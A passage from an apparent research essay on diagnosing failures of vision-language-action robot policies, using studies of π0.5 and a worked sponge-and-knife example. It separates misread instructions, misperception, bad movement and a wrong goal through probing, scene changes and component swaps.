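Chen and colleagues come closest to a full diagnosis. They changed the instruction or the layout in 381 trials of π0.5 and compared the arm's movements with the demonstrated tasks. In 69 per cent of the trials, the arm followed a familiar behaviour, usually the one for the original task. In 27 per cent, it did what the changed task required, at least approximately, and in only 4 per cent did it make no coherent movement.

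Chen and colleagues also examined the backbone's internal states in 45 LIBERO-Goal failures where the arm carried out a different demonstrated task. They gave the backbone the same picture with each of the ten training instructions, and ranked the resulting states by their similarity to the state under the changed instruction. The task the arm performed ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases, compared with 22 when they ranked the instructions by wording alone. In most of these failures, then, the backbone's state already resembled the one for the wrong task before the expert acted. This suggests a misread instruction, but it doesn't prove that the resemblance caused the arm to perform the wrong task.

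The proposed repair adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. On a real arm, with the total number of demonstrations fixed, this raised success at unseen positions from 3 to 35 of 40 attempts. But the improvement does little to identify the original fault, because the new demonstrations teach perception, movement and choice of target together.

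### Working through the sponge and the knife

No published study appears to have taken a single VLA failure through all the checks that would separate the four explanations. For the invented robot, they might go as follows:

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request out of the backbone | "knife" | misread instruction |
| | "sponge", at the knife's position | misperceived scene |
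| | "sponge", at the sponge's position | bad movement or another goal |
| Move the objects | arm follows the knife | the knife is the target, for whatever reason |
| | arm takes whatever lies in the old place | a remembered place |
| | arm heads for the sponge, hits the knife only when they are close | bad movement |
| Remove the instruction | arm still takes the knife | the scene's default |
| | arm no longer takes the knife | the words help to select it |
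| Strengthen "sponge" in the backbone | arm fetches the sponge, wherever it lies | the expert can do the task but received a weak or wrong signal |
| | arm still takes the knife | the edit missed, or the expert overrides it |
| Replace the expert, keep the backbone | arm fetches the sponge | the old expert helped to choose the knife |
| | arm still takes the knife | the choice probably comes from the backbone |

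No single row is decisive. A probe may find the word "sponge" in states that the expert doesn't use. An empty instruction is unusual enough to disturb the policy, so the experimenter should also ask for a third object, such as a cup. The replacement expert should be trained on balanced demonstrations with the same frozen backbone. Overwriting activations in the old expert's last layers with those recorded during a sponge task would only reproduce the recorded movement.

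The case for a wrong goal in the expert would be strongest if the backbone encoded the sponge and its position correctly, the arm followed the knife around the counter with or without the instruction, strengthening "sponge" had no effect, and the arm fetched the sponge when given a new expert.

Suppose one of these results were different, and strengthening "sponge" in the backbone also worked. This could happen if the arm goes to the sponge whenever the backbone's signal for it exceeds the expert's bias towards the knife. With a signal of 1 and a bias of 2, the arm takes the knife. Raising the signal to 3 or lowering the bias to 0 would fix this. One engineer could then say that the backbone barely registered the instruction, and another that the expert has a wrong goal, and each could cite a successful edit as evidence.

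To decide between a misunderstood instruction and a wrong goal, researchers need a standard for how strong the signal ought to be. They could measure it for other objects that the robot fetches on request when no knife is present. If those signals are around 3, the sponge's signal is unusually weak, which favours a misunderstanding. If they are also around 1, the bias towards the knife is what's unusual, which favours a wrong goal. Using the robot's successes with other objects as the standard is sensible, but it is still a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.
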